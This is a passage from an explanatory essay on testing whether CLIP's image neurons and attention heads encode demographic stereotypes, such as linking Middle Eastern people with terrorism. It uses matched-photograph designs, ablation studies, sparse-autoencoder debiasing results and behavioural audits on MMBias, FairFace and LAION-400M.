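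Well-chosen place names can help show whether a neuron responds to a region or to a topic associated with it. Kabul and Mogadishu are outside the Middle East by most definitions but often appear in reports of attacks, while Amman and Doha are in the Middle East and appear in such reports much less often. A neuron that responds to the region should respond more to Amman and Doha, and one that responds to news about attacks, more to Kabul and Mogadishu. For the immigration neuron, a researcher could compare Montevideo, a Latin American capital that seldom comes up in American arguments about immigration, with Lampedusa, an Italian island known for migrant arrivals.

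These are still printed words, so the limits described above apply. They can help determine whether the neuron responds to a region or a topic, but they can't show how it responds to people.

### Matched images

A stronger test varies the group and the context separately. In the simplest version, the researcher collects four sets of photographs without visible text: people from the Middle East at a picnic, other people at a similar picnic, people from the Middle East after an attack, and other people after a similar attack. The average activation in each set then fits the equation

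$$a=\alpha+gG+cC+iGC$$

where $G$ is 1 for people from the Middle East and 0 for others, and $C$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a picnic. The number $g$ is how much more the neuron responds to people from the region when nothing violent is happening. The number $c$ is the effect of an attack on pictures of other people, and $i$ is any extra effect when the attack involves people from the region.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron's averages are 0.1 for other people at a picnic, 0.6 for people from the region at a picnic, 4.0 for an attack involving other people and 4.6 for an attack involving people from the region. Then $g$ is 0.5, $c$ is 3.9 and $i$ is 0.1. "Terrorism" would be a fair name for this neuron, since its top pictures would be nearly all attacks. But it would also respond more to people from the region at a picnic than to other people at a picnic, and a list of its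 top pictures would not show that difference.

The rival explanations of the terrorism neuron predict different results:

| Explanation | Picnic: people from the region compared with others ($g$) | Attack compared with picnic ($c$) | What else would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype about people | Higher | Higher | Other CLIP models show the same pairing |
| Topic unit for news of conflict | About equal | Higher | Place names follow the news, even outside the region |
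| Two unrelated concepts in one neuron | Higher | Higher | Other CLIP models do not show the pairing |
| Response to printed words only | About equal | About equal | Adding printed words to the photographs restores the response |
| Accidental response to a map | About equal | Higher | The response to the region disappears on other maps |

A fairly large $i$ with $g$ near zero would suggest a neuron for attacks in the Middle East specifically, a case the table does not cover. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built artificial neurons with both kinds of behaviour to test their labelling system. Some responded to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and others to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash.

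Four sets are not quite enough, because "people from the Middle East" mixes appearance, clothing, religion and place. A better design would also vary the setting by showing similar families in a park in Amman and a park in Lyon. It could add Indonesian Muslims and Lebanese Christians to separate religion from region. The comparison group should include people from several parts of the world, because if it were entirely French, a difference might come from the neuron's associations with France.

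Real photographs are hard to match so closely, so editing software is an obvious shortcut. The system by Rott Shaham and colleagues could generate and edit pictures to test its hypotheses, and they tried it on units from several models, including a CLIP ResNet. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later system with similar tools. Researchers who audit CLIP's outputs already use controlled sets of faces, some of which might also be suitable here.

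Generated pictures can show that a unit's label is wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in an image classifier. The pictures that activated it most strongly suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They generated new pictures of each and measured how reliably the neuron responded. The coat pictures scored 0.98 out of 1, and the beard pictures scored 0.26.

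Image generators, like CLIP, have learned from captioned pictures, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. If a researcher asks for a Middle Eastern family at a picnic, the generator may add dust, dark clothing or a ruined wall, and the neuron's response would then partly measure the generator's stereotypes. Stable Diffusion v1.5, which Rott Shaham and colleagues used, also relies on a CLIP text encoder to interpret prompts. I would therefore base the main result on real photographs and use edited ones as a second check. People who do not know the hypothesis should first rate both sets for mood, danger and quality, and the researcher should discard pairs whose ratings do not match.

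The number of pictures matters because a second response is likely to be weak. If the researcher compares matched pairs, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n\approx 7.8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference and $\sigma$ is how much the difference varies from pair to pair. For a difference one fifth the size of that variation, this comes to nearly 200 pairs. Twenty pairs would reliably detect only a difference more than three times as large. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that their own system tends to draw conclusions from small samples and to favour its existing hypothesis, and people do both as well.

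A positive result for $g$ would establish the first premise for photographs of people, but not the second, because a stereotype and two unrelated concepts in one neuron would produce the same four averages. To distinguish between them, the researcher can repeat the test on the other CLIP models from 2021. Neuron numbers do not match across models, so in each model the researcher would use half of the attack pictures to find the neurons that respond most to attacks, then measure those neurons' responses to the picnic pictures. If the neurons in all four models respond more to people from the Middle East, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

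## Whether the unit affects the model's output

The fourth premise in the argument for bias is that the model uses the association. Matched photographs could show that the terrorism neuron responds more to people from the Middle East at a picnic than to other people at a similar one. But CLIP's users see only how well an image matches a caption, and the neuron's response may change that match a great deal or hardly at all. Testing this requires changing the unit and measuring what happens to the output.

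### From a neuron to a caption

After the layer that Goh and colleagues studied, the image encoder has only one more step, attention pooling. To see how each neuron affects the match with a caption, they ignored where in the picture it fires. The similarity between an image and a text then takes a simple form:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)\approx\frac{x^{\top}Wy}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x$ lists the activations of the layer's neurons, $y$ is the text encoder's vector, and $W$ is a fixed matrix of learned weights. This form is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the image or the text when the other is fixed. Neuron $k$ adds $x_k(Wy)_k$ to the numerator, where $x_k$ is its activation and $(Wy)_k$ is a weight that depends only on the caption. Goh and colleagues concede that the approximation is somewhat extreme.

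Even small contributions can matter, because CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a neuron adds 0.01 more to a photograph's similarity with "a bombing" than to its similarity with "a street market". That multiplies the odds of the first caption against the second by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. If the neuron adds 0.001 more, it multiplies the odds by about 1.1, which would rarely change which caption is most probable. Two neurons with identical top pictures could differ this much, because $W$ can't be inferred from the pictures.

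Goh and colleagues used the formula to study how CLIP recognises emotions. For each word in a long list of emotions, they wrote prompts such as "i am feeling bored", calculated each image neuron's weight, and fitted a model to find the few neurons that best distinguished that emotion from the others. They cleaned up the resulting lists by hand. "Bored" was a combination of a relaxed neuron and a grumpy one. More troublingly, "accepted" included the LGBT neuron, "confident" included a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" included one for Asian culture.

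The last result is closer to evidence of bias than anything the article reports about terrorism, because it connects a neuron for a group with a caption. If the formula is roughly right, a photograph that activates the Asian culture neuron moves closer to captions about feeling pressured, regardless of the facial expressions of the people in it. The team also tested some of these links by giving the model a blank image, artificially raising the strongest neuron for each emotion shown in the article, and confirming that the match with the emotion word improved. The test covered only the strongest neuron in each combination, so it may not have included the one for Asian culture. It also shows that a neuron can change the output for a blank image, which is weaker evidence than showing that it does so for ordinary photographs.

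The article does not report such a check for the terrorism or immigration neurons, or any weights linking either one to captions. Anyone can calculate these weights because OpenAI released the model.

A neuron's odd pairing has led researchers to a real error before. They found that a text-responsive neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. When they printed dollar signs on ImageNet photographs, a classifier built on CLIP's activations labelled 36.4% of them as piggy banks. They also found a neuron for waste containers, and when they printed "trash" on photographs, the classifier labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers. They did not switch the neurons off, so other neurons may have caused part of the effect. A similar experiment could print "Islam" on ordinary street scenes and measure how much CLIP's scores for captions about attacks rise relative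 to other captions. This would test only whether CLIP links the printed word with attacks.

### Why switching off one neuron can mislead

Ablation is the more direct test. A researcher would hold the terrorism neuron at its average activation and check whether peaceful scenes become less similar to captions about attacks. But redundant neurons can hide the effect, and so can self-repair in vision transformers, where later layers can partly compensate for a missing signal.

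Gandelsman and colleagues devised a measure that avoids the second difficulty. They call it the second-order effect, because it follows a neuron's contribution through exactly one further step, the attention heads of later layers, and from there straight to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ it is

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n\big)$$

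The first bracket, which depends on the image, multiplies the neuron's activation $p_i$ at location $i$ by the attention $a_i$ that head $h$ in layer $l'$ gives to that location. The second bracket depends only on the network's weights. The vector $w_n$ is what the neuron writes into the residual stream, $W^{l',h}$ is the matrix the head applies to it, and $P$ projects the result into the space that images and captions share. The sum is the neuron's contribution to the image's final vector by this route.

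The estimated effect of a group of neurons depends heavily on how it is measured. In a small CLIP vision transformer, the researchers took all the neurons in one late layer and replaced their second-order effects with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations and let the later layers run on the altered signal, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair by the later layers. The first figure is the better guide to how much the intact model relies on these neurons, while the second is more useful to an engineer who plans to delete them, because it describes the model that would remain.

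Average accuracy is a poor way to judge a single neuron, because each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. If ablating a neuron changed the prediction for half of those images, fewer than 1% of all predictions would change. Researchers therefore have to test a neuron on images that activate it. For the terrorism neuron, these should include the peaceful scenes at issue in the dispute, even if they activate it only moderately.

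The terrorism neuron is in one respect easier to test than a neuron in a vision transformer, because it is in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet and no later layers of neurons can compensate if it is removed. Other neurons in the same layer may still carry the same association, and the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" across the layer suggests that some do. Ablating neurons one after another, starting with those that add most to the match with captions about attacks, would show how many contribute to the association.

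Gandelsman and colleagues looked for unrelated concepts that share neurons, then generated pictures containing a concept that shares neurons with the wrong answer. CLIP misclassified these pictures at a significant rate. Neuron 1257's pairing of dark-skinned people with gorillas could therefore affect labels even if the pairing is accidental.

### Female doctors, nurses and four attention heads

The most detailed causal test of a demographic association in CLIP's image encoder concerns gender and occupation. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) studied a large vision transformer with 384 attention heads, trained on the public LAION-2B collection. The model sorted 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations with 64.3% accuracy.

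To measure bias, they took all the pictures of one occupation and compared the labels that the model gave to men and to women. Cramér's $V$ summarises the difference:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from those expected if gender made no difference, $N$ is the number of pictures, $G$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of predicted occupations. $V$ is 0 when men and women get the same mix of labels and 1 when gender and label correspond as closely as possible. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of the 42 occupations, with an average $V$ of 0.381 across them. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

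The researchers then looked for the heads responsible. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's output over the relevant photographs and compared the result with the text vectors for the occupation and for six demographic categories (male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older). They flagged a head if its output pointed clearly towards one demographic category and also had some connection with the occupation. As a second source of evidence, they labelled the heads automatically, using a method that normally chooses from 3,497 general descriptions. They added the six categories and 42 occupations to that list so that the method could choose a demographic word instead of a description of a colour, place or object.

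The analysis identified four attention heads in the last three layers as possible sources of gender bias. Replacing their output with its average lowered the bias measure $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy slightly, to 64.7%. Doing the same to ten random sets of four heads from the same layers left $V$ at 0.381 on average. About 95% of the measured bias therefore remained, but the reduction was specific to the chosen heads.

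Most of the change came from one head in the final layer, which Yasser and colleagues call L23H4. This is what happened to the photographs of doctors:

| Heads ablated | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 0.399 |
| L23H4 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 0.237 |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 0.212 |

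Ablating L23H4 raised the number of women in this group with the correct label from 24 to 47, out of 179. The number labelled as nurses fell by 31, which means that most of the pictures no longer labelled as nurses were given the right occupation. This is good evidence that the head contributed to mislabelling female doctors as nurses.

Ablation improved some results but lowered accuracy on pictures of nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because the signal that made CLIP call female doctors nurses had also helped it recognise nurses. Among craftspeople, ablating L23H4 raised the share of women labelled correctly from 31.6% to 39.2% and lowered the share of men from 41.5% to 38.6%. This made accuracy more equal between the two groups, but there were far more men, so the model made more mistakes overall, with 12 more women and 17 fewer men labelled correctly. Yasser and colleagues warn that ablation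 can displace bias in this way and leave a model biased in a different direction, and they present it as a diagnostic test rather than a repair.

The same procedure failed for age. Ablating the three heads it selected lowered the average $V$ for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among security guards, where the age gap was widest, the bias rose slightly, though only 29 of the guards were older people. Ablating these "age" heads lowered gender bias by 0.015, several times as much as it lowered age bias, because L23H4 was in both sets. Based on selection alone, L23H4 would be called both an age head and a gender head, but the ablation supports only the gender label.

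One weakness is that the researchers chose the cut-offs for suspicion by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one with the lowest gender bias, on the same photographs they used to report the result. The random comparison is an average of ten draws, not the best of thousands, so it does not fully correct for this. If results for random sets followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 would lower $V$ by roughly 0.007. The observed drop of 0.019 is much larger, so the search probably does not explain all of it, but a test on new photographs would measure the effect more reliably.

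None of the study's six demographic categories refers to race, religion or region, so the procedure could not have flagged a head for associating the Middle East with violence.

### Separating a group from an association

A head can carry information about gender without being the one that associates gender with nursing. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of head for a less sensitive association, between birds and backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a waterbird for a landbird when the photograph shows it on land. They took pictures in which the bird and background didn't match, compared the ones the model got wrong with the ones it got right, and looked for heads that contributed more to the errors.

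Ablating these heads reduced the errors but did comparatively little harm to CLIP's ability to identify the background. CLIP could also still name bird and background together, as in "a landbird on ocean", nearly as well as before. Ablating a different set of heads, which carry the background itself, made CLIP much worse at telling land from water. The first set seems to represent the connection between backgrounds and birds.

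When Yeo and colleagues repeated the analysis for gender and occupation, the two sets of heads overlapped completely, so ablating them removes information about gender along with the association. They suggest this may be because a background fills much of a picture, whereas gender is a property of the person and takes up less space. Nobody has run this comparison for regions. The result might resemble the one for the birds' backgrounds when the regional cue is architecture or landscape, and the one for gender when the cue is a face.

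They also tested whether heads chosen in one setting matter in another. They picked the gender heads using computer-generated pictures of people at work, then searched a collection of real faces called FairFace with phrases such as "a photo of an evil person". The measure was MaxSkew, which many of these studies use:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\,\log\frac{r_g}{1/G}$$

Here $r_g$ is group $g$'s share of the top results, and $1/G$ is its share if all $G$ groups appeared equally often. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100. In the smallest of the three models, ablation lowered the score from 31.3 to 16.8. With two genders, this corresponds to a drop from about 68% of the results showing one gender to about 59%. The improvement was much smaller in the other two models, from 30.1 to 26.2 and from 13.3 to 12.0. In one model, then, the heads evidently have an effect beyond the pictures and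 occupations that the researchers used to find them.

Ablation can lower a model's MaxSkew score by damaging the model generally, without making it fairer. FairFace contains equal numbers of men and women, so a model that could no longer match images with captions at all would return men and women in roughly equal numbers and score close to zero.

This complicates the results of *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), which scored each head by how consistently the five captions that best describe it fit a single label, then switched off the most consistent heads in six CLIP models. Race skew across 104 occupations usually fell, with the biggest drop, from 64.6 to 55.6, in one of OpenAI's medium-sized vision transformers. But this also cut that model's accuracy at recognising countries from 22.8% to 10.7% and roughly halved its accuracy on a set of difficult photographs. In OpenAI's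 larger model, where switching off heads did much less damage, race skew rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8.

Madasu and colleagues found that removing the consistent heads affected accuracy far more than removing random heads, but they report no such comparison for skew. They conclude that the consistent heads are the main contributors to social bias, though general damage to the model would explain their figures almost as well. The labels of the ten heads they removed from the medium-sized model included "locations", "colors", "animals" and "settings", and none named a race or gender.

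The test of the location heads is more convincing because it checked a specific prediction. Removing only the heads labelled "locations" from the same model lowered its accuracy at recognising countries from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This supports the label and shows that the model uses these heads to identify places. It is the closest thing to a causal test of region units in CLIP, but it is not evidence about stereotypes.

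### Removing features that a sparse autoencoder finds

An attention head has many functions, so ablating it removes more than the association being studied. Features from a sparse autoencoder may allow more selective interventions. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeBiasLens, which uses such features to reduce gender, age and race bias.

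They trained an autoencoder on CLIP's responses to faces, without telling it who was in the pictures. Labels came in at the next stage. For each group $g$ in FairFace, the method collects the set $\mathcal{E}_g$ of features that are active on at least 90% of the group's pictures. It then discards every feature that also qualifies for another group:

$$\mathcal{N}_g=\mathcal{E}_g\setminus\bigcup_{h\neq g}\mathcal{E}_h$$

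The method labels the remaining feature with the highest average activation as the group's "social neuron". To reduce bias, it sets the chosen features to zero, reconstructs CLIP's vector from the others and mixes the result with the original vector, usually in a ratio of 60 to 40.

The rule is loose enough that a feature active on 91% of one group's pictures and 89% of another's counts as specific to the first. It can also be too strict, because it excludes a feature that responds to only two groups, even if that feature is what links both groups to crime. Most importantly, it can find features only for labelled groups. FairFace has labels for race, gender and age but not religion, and its pictures are close crops of faces, so a feature for mosques, border fences or headscarves in a crowd would have little chance of appearing.

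An and colleagues compared their chosen features with random ones. These are the skew scores for the medium-sized CLIP model at the usual mixing ratio:

| Skew measured | Random features removed | Gender features removed | Age features removed | Race features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Age | 95.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 94.9 |
| Race | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 55.8 |

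The age and race features each affected the skew they were named for. Removing the race features lowered race skew by 5.2 points more than removing random features did, and hardly affected the other two scores. Removing the gender features lowered gender skew barely more than removing random ones did. Gender skew was 18.8 without any intervention, and nearly all of the improvement came from replacing part of CLIP's vector with a reconstruction, regardless of which features were missing from it.

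*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes judging such results by ablation specificity, which is the effect on the intended target divided by the average size of the effect on everything else. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the target about as much as it affects other things. The paper applies the ratio to reconstructed features. The same calculation on the differences from random in the table gives about 10 for the race features, 11 for the age features and 1.3 for the gender features. These figures are rough because the three skews have different ranges.

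In a separate set of results in the supplement to An and colleagues' paper, removing only the race features lowered race skew by 6.4% and gender skew by 7.9%. Gender skew fell by almost exactly the same amount when the researchers removed only gender features or only age features, which again suggests a general effect of the procedure. They also trained a classifier to predict race from the altered vectors, and it was 70.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the original vectors. The intervention made search results more even but left nearly all the information about race in the vectors, where another application could still use it.

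Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the problem with reconstruction by subtracting only the selected features from CLIP's original vector, so any change in the output came from those features. They used the same size of model but studied only gender, and tried several ways of choosing which 16 features to remove.

The results depended heavily on how the features were chosen and on the test pictures. Bărbălau and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to recognise gender and removed the features it relied on most. Skew on FairFace fell from 0.33 to 0.22 (not multiplied by 100 here). On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the same procedure raised skew from 0.29 to 0.57 and reduced the model's accuracy at recognising hair colour in the worst-served group almost to chance. A second method chose features whose activity tracked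 how well each picture matched the captions "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". It lowered skew on CelebA to 0.24 with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers conclude from their wider results that this method fails to find the relevant features.

Their explanation is that the autoencoder has no pure feature for "male" or "female". Its features represent something like "human and male", so removing them also removes information about hair and eyes. They got better results by calculating the difference between the male and female features and removing only that direction. A feature labelled "Muslim" might similarly combine faith with clothing, skin colour and typical settings, in which case zeroing it would remove all of them.

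Many units have no reliable effect on the output. Joseph and colleagues measured how precisely they could steer CLIP's output by changing one unit at a time, and classed only 10–15% of neurons and autoencoder features as steerable. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports that changes to visual features generally work in the intended direction but do not give exact control. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that zeroing or reversing the most active features consistently lowered CLIP's classification accuracy, so the features do affect the output as a group. But changing a single feature may not change the output, even if the feature has a sensible label.

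A flawed test can also make an intervention appear to have no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an early version of the steering test pushed one feature in the wrong direction. The network's output stage cut off the resulting negative values, so the measured effect was exactly zero even though the feature worked.

### What ablation could establish about the terrorism neuron

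Suppose ablating the terrorism neuron made photographs of families from the Middle East less similar to captions about attacks but not to captions about picnics, and ablating random neurons from the same layer had no such effect. This result would satisfy the fourth premise for those pictures and captions.

Ablation would not confirm the name "terrorism", because it measures only the neuron's contribution, which in the bilinear formula is its activation multiplied by its weight for the caption. For example, one hypothetical neuron might respond weakly to the family, with an activation of 0.5, and have a weight of 0.02 for captions about attacks. Another might respond to everything from the region, with an activation of 2 for the family, and have a weight of 0.005 for the same captions. Both contribute 0.01, so ablating either has the same effect on those captions. The first might deserve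 the name "terrorism". The second is an ordinary region neuron, and the objectionable link lies in how the model connects it to captions, which an auditor who searched only for neurons with alarming labels would miss.

A test that finds no effect on the output would not show that the model lacks the association, because other neurons might carry it or the test pictures might not activate this one.

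A more informative experiment would measure how much of a gap between groups passes through the neuron. The researcher would compare matched pictures of families at picnics and measure how much closer CLIP places Middle Eastern families than other families to captions about attacks. They would then set the neuron to the same level for both groups and measure the gap again. If it shrank from 0.012 to 0.009 (invented figures), the neuron would account for a quarter of the gap. Repeating this with pictures of soldiers and ruined buildings would help separate the stereotype from the news topic.

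## Whether behaviour and training data agree

Measuring how much of a gap passes through a neuron makes sense only if CLIP's output has such a gap. Goh and colleagues did not look for one. Other researchers have since run behavioural audits, which compare how CLIP matches pictures of different groups with captions, without examining its internal units. Another team has counted the contents of captions in a public training set. If the terrorism and immigration neurons reflect something the model learned, the same associations should appear in both the audit results and the training captions.

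### Flickr photographs and a list of words

The audit closest in subject to the 2021 article uses MMBias, a set of test pictures from *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023). Janghorbani and de Melo assembled the set because earlier audits had covered little besides gender and race. It has 3,500 photographs from Flickr, 250 for each of 14 groups, including five religions and four nationalities. One of the nationalities is "Arab", which covers several countries. The audit tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer trained on the same data as RN50x4.

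Janghorbani and de Melo compared each group's pictures with 120 words, half positive and half negative, and listed the 15 closest words. For Arab pictures, "terrorist" came first with a score of 22.0, followed by "extremist" at 21.2. For Mexican pictures, "undocumented" came first at 22.4, ahead of "greed" and "illegal". For pictures representing Islam, "terrorist" again scored 22.0, just behind "impoverished".

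The scores look like cosine similarities multiplied by 100. If so, the preferences are clear but not overwhelming. "Respectful" scored 20.8 for Arab pictures, so if "respectful" and "terrorist" were the only options, CLIP would favour "terrorist" by odds of about 3.3 to 1 for a typical picture.

A high rank can also mean that a word is close to pictures in general. "Unjust" made the top 15 for 11 of the 14 groups, including Christians, Buddhists and Americans. "Terrorist" was more selective, appearing only for Arabs, Muslims and Jews. "Undocumented" appeared only for Mexicans and Americans, and was the second closest negative word for Americans, at 19.6. A more likely reason than a stereotype about Americans is that captions about undocumented immigrants often accompany pictures of American flags, courthouses and demonstrations. Some of the score for Mexican pictures may come from the same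 news topic.

To express such differences as one number, Janghorbani and de Melo used an effect size that other researchers had developed for word vectors. Let $A$ be the unpleasant words and $B$ the pleasant ones. Each picture $w$ gets the score

$$\phi(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size for two groups of pictures, $X$ and $Y$, is

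$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}\phi(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}\phi(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\phi(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means that the pictures in $X$ are closer to the unpleasant words. $d$ was 1.28 for Arabs compared with Americans, 1.13 for Mexicans compared with Americans, and 1.72 for Muslims compared with Christians. These values are large, because $d$ cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 1.28 means that a random picture from the Arab group is closer to the unpleasant words than a random picture from the American group about 88% of the time. A $d$ of 1.72 means the same for Muslims compared with Christians about 99% of the time.

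Because $d$ divides a difference by the spread, a small but consistent difference can produce a large $d$. The same $d$ could come from a gap in similarity of 0.002, which would rarely change a classification, or from a gap of 0.02. The measure also treats all unpleasant words alike, so it cannot distinguish an association with terrorism from one with poverty.

The pictures in MMBias are a bigger problem. A Flickr search for Arab subjects may return soldiers and ruined buildings along with portraits and markets, and a photograph of a protest may include a banner with the word "undocumented", which CLIP can read. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that their pictures contain many stereotypes and do not represent the groups. They also found that the Arab and Muslim pictures overlap in CLIP's vector space, so MMBias is poorly suited to separating region from religion.

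One of their tests bears more directly on image neurons because it uses no words. It compared each group's pictures with photographs of pleasant subjects, such as babies and butterflies, and unpleasant ones, such as injury and prison. The effect for Arabs compared with Americans was 1.56, so the image encoder alone produces a difference. It needs a separate test because the two encoders can differ. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found a strong association between gender and science in CLIP's text vectors, but the association in its image vectors was small, non-significant and in the opposite direction. A biased match between a picture and a caption can therefore come from the text encoder, which contains none of the 2021 neurons.

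Janghorbani and de Melo also tested two models of a different design, ALBEF and ViLT, using a different scale. Both matched Christian pictures with positive words more than they did Muslim pictures, but they showed almost no difference between Arabs and Americans (0.11 and −0.03), so training on pictures with captions does not always produce every association found in CLIP.

### Portraits without scenes

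Portraits remove most of the surroundings that complicate MMBias. For *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI had CLIP classify 10,000 portraits, with options that included crime labels such as "thief" and animal labels such as "gorilla". CLIP chose crime labels more often for men than for women. It chose an animal label for about 14% of the Black people and for under 8% of the people in every other racial group. The animal result is the closest behavioural parallel to neuron 1257, but it combines four labels, one of them simply "animal", so it does not show how often CLIP chose "gorilla".

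*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader test on the same collection, FairFace. The collection has about 108,500 faces from seven racial groups in roughly equal numbers. The researchers compiled 374 words on subjects such as crime, politics, religion and work, and put each into a short caption, such as "a photo of a terrorist". They then used four CLIP-type models to rank the faces by similarity to each caption, and examined the top 100.

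The search for a terrorist returned mostly Middle Eastern men. An even split across race and gender would have included about seven of them. Hamidieh and colleagues also scored the association between each caption $c$ and group $G$ across the whole collection:

$$\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{g\in G}\cos(c,g)-\operatorname*{mean}_{g'\notin G}\cos(c,g')}{\operatorname*{std}_{u}\cos(c,u)}$$

The standard deviation in the denominator is calculated across all the faces. For Middle Eastern faces, "terrorist" scored 1.05 under criminal justice and 1.11 under politics. For Latino faces, the highest-scoring word under education and employment was "undocumented", at 0.64. "Felon" scored 0.37 for Black faces, and "psychopath" scored 0.32 for White faces.

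These scores come from OpenCLIP, a large vision transformer that a group outside OpenAI trained on the public LAION-2B collection. But Hamidieh and colleagues report that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 also associates "terrorist" much more with Middle Eastern men than with other groups.

A score of 1.05 leaves a lot of overlap between groups. If the similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a random Middle Eastern face would score higher than a random face from another group about 79% of the time. Yet nearly 90 of the top 100 results would be Middle Eastern, because a search returns only the highest-ranked faces. A moderate difference in averages can therefore give users a very lopsided page of results.

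Portraits help distinguish a stereotype from an association with news topics. They show no bombed streets and few if any weapons or banners, so a model that linked terrorism only with scenes of conflict would be unlikely to rank Middle Eastern faces first. This test of the model's output is roughly equivalent to the picnic comparison for neurons, and the result suggests that CLIP-type models associate terrorism with how people look.

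The evidence on religion is less consistent. Of the religious words on the list, which included "muslim", OpenCLIP matched Middle Eastern faces most closely with "jewish", at 1.08. The words that activate the 2021 terrorism neuron link terrorism with Islam, whereas the portraits link it with a type of face. A model could learn either association without the other.

### Reducing one bias can increase another

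One of the four models, DebiasCLIP, is a version of CLIP that other researchers modified to reduce gender bias. Hamidieh and colleagues found that it had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias, so an auditor who measured only gender would have recorded an improvement. DebiasCLIP associated "terrorist" even more strongly with Middle Eastern men than OpenAI's model did, and less strongly with Middle Eastern women.

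DebiasCLIP is a ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches than the ViT-B/32 it was compared with, so some of the difference between them may not come from the modification. An unmodified ViT-B/16 would have been a better baseline.

Averages across many words can also hide a problem with one of them. OpenCLIP had the most racially even search results of the four models overall, despite its score of 1.05 for "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces.

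### Smiles, lighting and other differences between faces

FairFace shows only faces, but its portraits also differ in expression, lighting, beards and headscarves, and these may not be equally common in every group. If the Middle Eastern men in FairFace smile less than the other men, part of their score for "terrorist" could come from that. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the dataset shows only faces, the associations must come entirely from the model's own biases.

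Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured how much such details matter using 18,000 computer-generated faces in which age, smiling, lighting and pose vary one at a time. Each set starts from six versions of one invented person (Asian, Black or White, and male or female) that otherwise look as similar as possible. They compared the faces with words psychologists use to study first impressions, such as "friendly".

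Changing the smile altered CLIP's judgements more than changing the age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. The judgements varied more between individuals in the same demographic group than between groups. Black women stood out most, with the lowest competence score of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling. CLIP also rated young Black women as the most competent, but the rating fell steeply by old age. That pattern was much less clear in two collections of real photographs, one of them FairFace. Other differences between the pictures probably obscured it, so uncontrolled photographs can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

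Images of some groups also match any caption about a person better than images of other groups do. Hausladen and colleagues found that even "a photo of a person" was closer to Asian women and further from Black men, so they subtracted the score for a neutral caption from every result. Hamidieh and colleagues did not make this correction, but it probably would not remove their main result. If OpenCLIP matched Middle Eastern faces better with every caption, all the words should score high for them, but the highest-scoring health word reached only 0.17.

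The study does not test either of the 2021 associations, because its generated faces include no Middle Eastern or Latino people and it covers one CLIP model. A version that added Middle Eastern faces and kept the smile and lighting the same would test the association with "terrorist" much better than FairFace does.

### Crime words in LAION-400M

Researchers don't have access to OpenAI's training data, so those who want to trace an association to captions usually use LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. Other groups have trained their own CLIP models on it.

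Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find people in these pictures and label their perceived gender and race. They labelled about 200 million people, although more than half got the racial label "unclear". The team then selected the pictures whose captions contain any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole collection:

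| Perceived group | Appearances with crime words, compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
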